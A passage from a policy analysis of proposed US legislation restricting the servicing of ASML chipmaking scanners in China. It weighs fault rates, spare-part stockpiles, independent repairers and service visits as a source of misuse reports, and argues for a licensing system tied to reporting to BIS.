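The fault rate is invented, and nobody outside ASML and its customers seems to know the real one. If the rate were one in a hundred, about 291 scanners would still be running after three years even without independent repairers, and the ban would hardly matter. Factories can also buy spare parts in advance. Under the Senate text they might have 150 to 240 days' warning, enough time to build a large stockpile.

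Counting the machines still running might also understate the ban's effect. Without proper calibration, a scanner will probably lose precision before it stops working. Older chips tolerate more misalignment, so poor maintenance could reduce the output of advanced chips first, which is what the ban's supporters want.

### Can independent repairers replace ASML?

The best public evidence that independent engineers can maintain these machines comes from reports of upgraded ASML machines in Chinese factories. If those reports are right, the engineers who did the upgrades could probably handle much routine maintenance too.

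The same reports suggest that parts are a bigger constraint than labour, since factories had to find them on secondary markets. Former ASML specialists can train colleagues, but they can't make replacement lenses. The supply of old machines to dismantle for parts is also limited, and allied governments could restrict it further. Strict controls on parts might therefore achieve much of the intended effect even if some of the maker's technicians stayed, whereas banning technicians would accomplish little if parts were still easy to buy.

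### Have service visits revealed misuse?

Fouquet's claim that service gives ASML useful knowledge is plausible, since a technician can see a machine's settings and read its logs. But there is no well-documented public case of a toolmaker finding misuse in a Chinese chip factory during a service visit and then reporting it. Such cases might still exist, since companies and governments have reasons to keep them confidential.

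The public record is less encouraging. Cadence's field engineers had visited a Chinese military university's campus, yet the company kept selling to the customer there for years. In the ASML case, a newspaper reported the upgrades, and none of the accounts describes ASML's technicians discovering them. A supplier that earns a billion dollars a year from servicing also has a financial reason not to look closely for problems.

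The value of access therefore depends on what the maker is required to do with the information. Under the present rules, a supplier that finds evidence of misuse must stop work but generally doesn't have to tell BIS, so it could leave without the government learning of the misuse.

The House version could change this without banning all servicing. If every repair at a covered factory needed a licence, BIS could approve repairs on condition that it received a report on the machine's configuration and recent use, with copies of its logs. It could refuse service at factories already known to make advanced chips, and allow it at older factories only as long as they kept reporting. The policy of denial in the original bill would rule out trading service for information, because an operator certain to be refused has no reason to disclose anything.

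Licensing would have its own drawbacks, mainly BIS's long delays. The logs would not show everything, because a factory could tamper with them or move sensitive work to machines that nobody services.

The available evidence supports closing the gap between American and allied suppliers at known advanced factories more strongly than it supports banning the servicing of immersion scanners throughout China. American firms are already almost certain to be refused licences for those factories, and their withdrawal achieves much less while other suppliers can replace them. At older factories, a countrywide ban would end whatever ASML can learn from servicing its scanners, and nobody has measured the effect the ban would have. This judgement would change if ASML's fault records showed that its scanners soon fail without servicing, or if years of licensed visits produced no useful reports.
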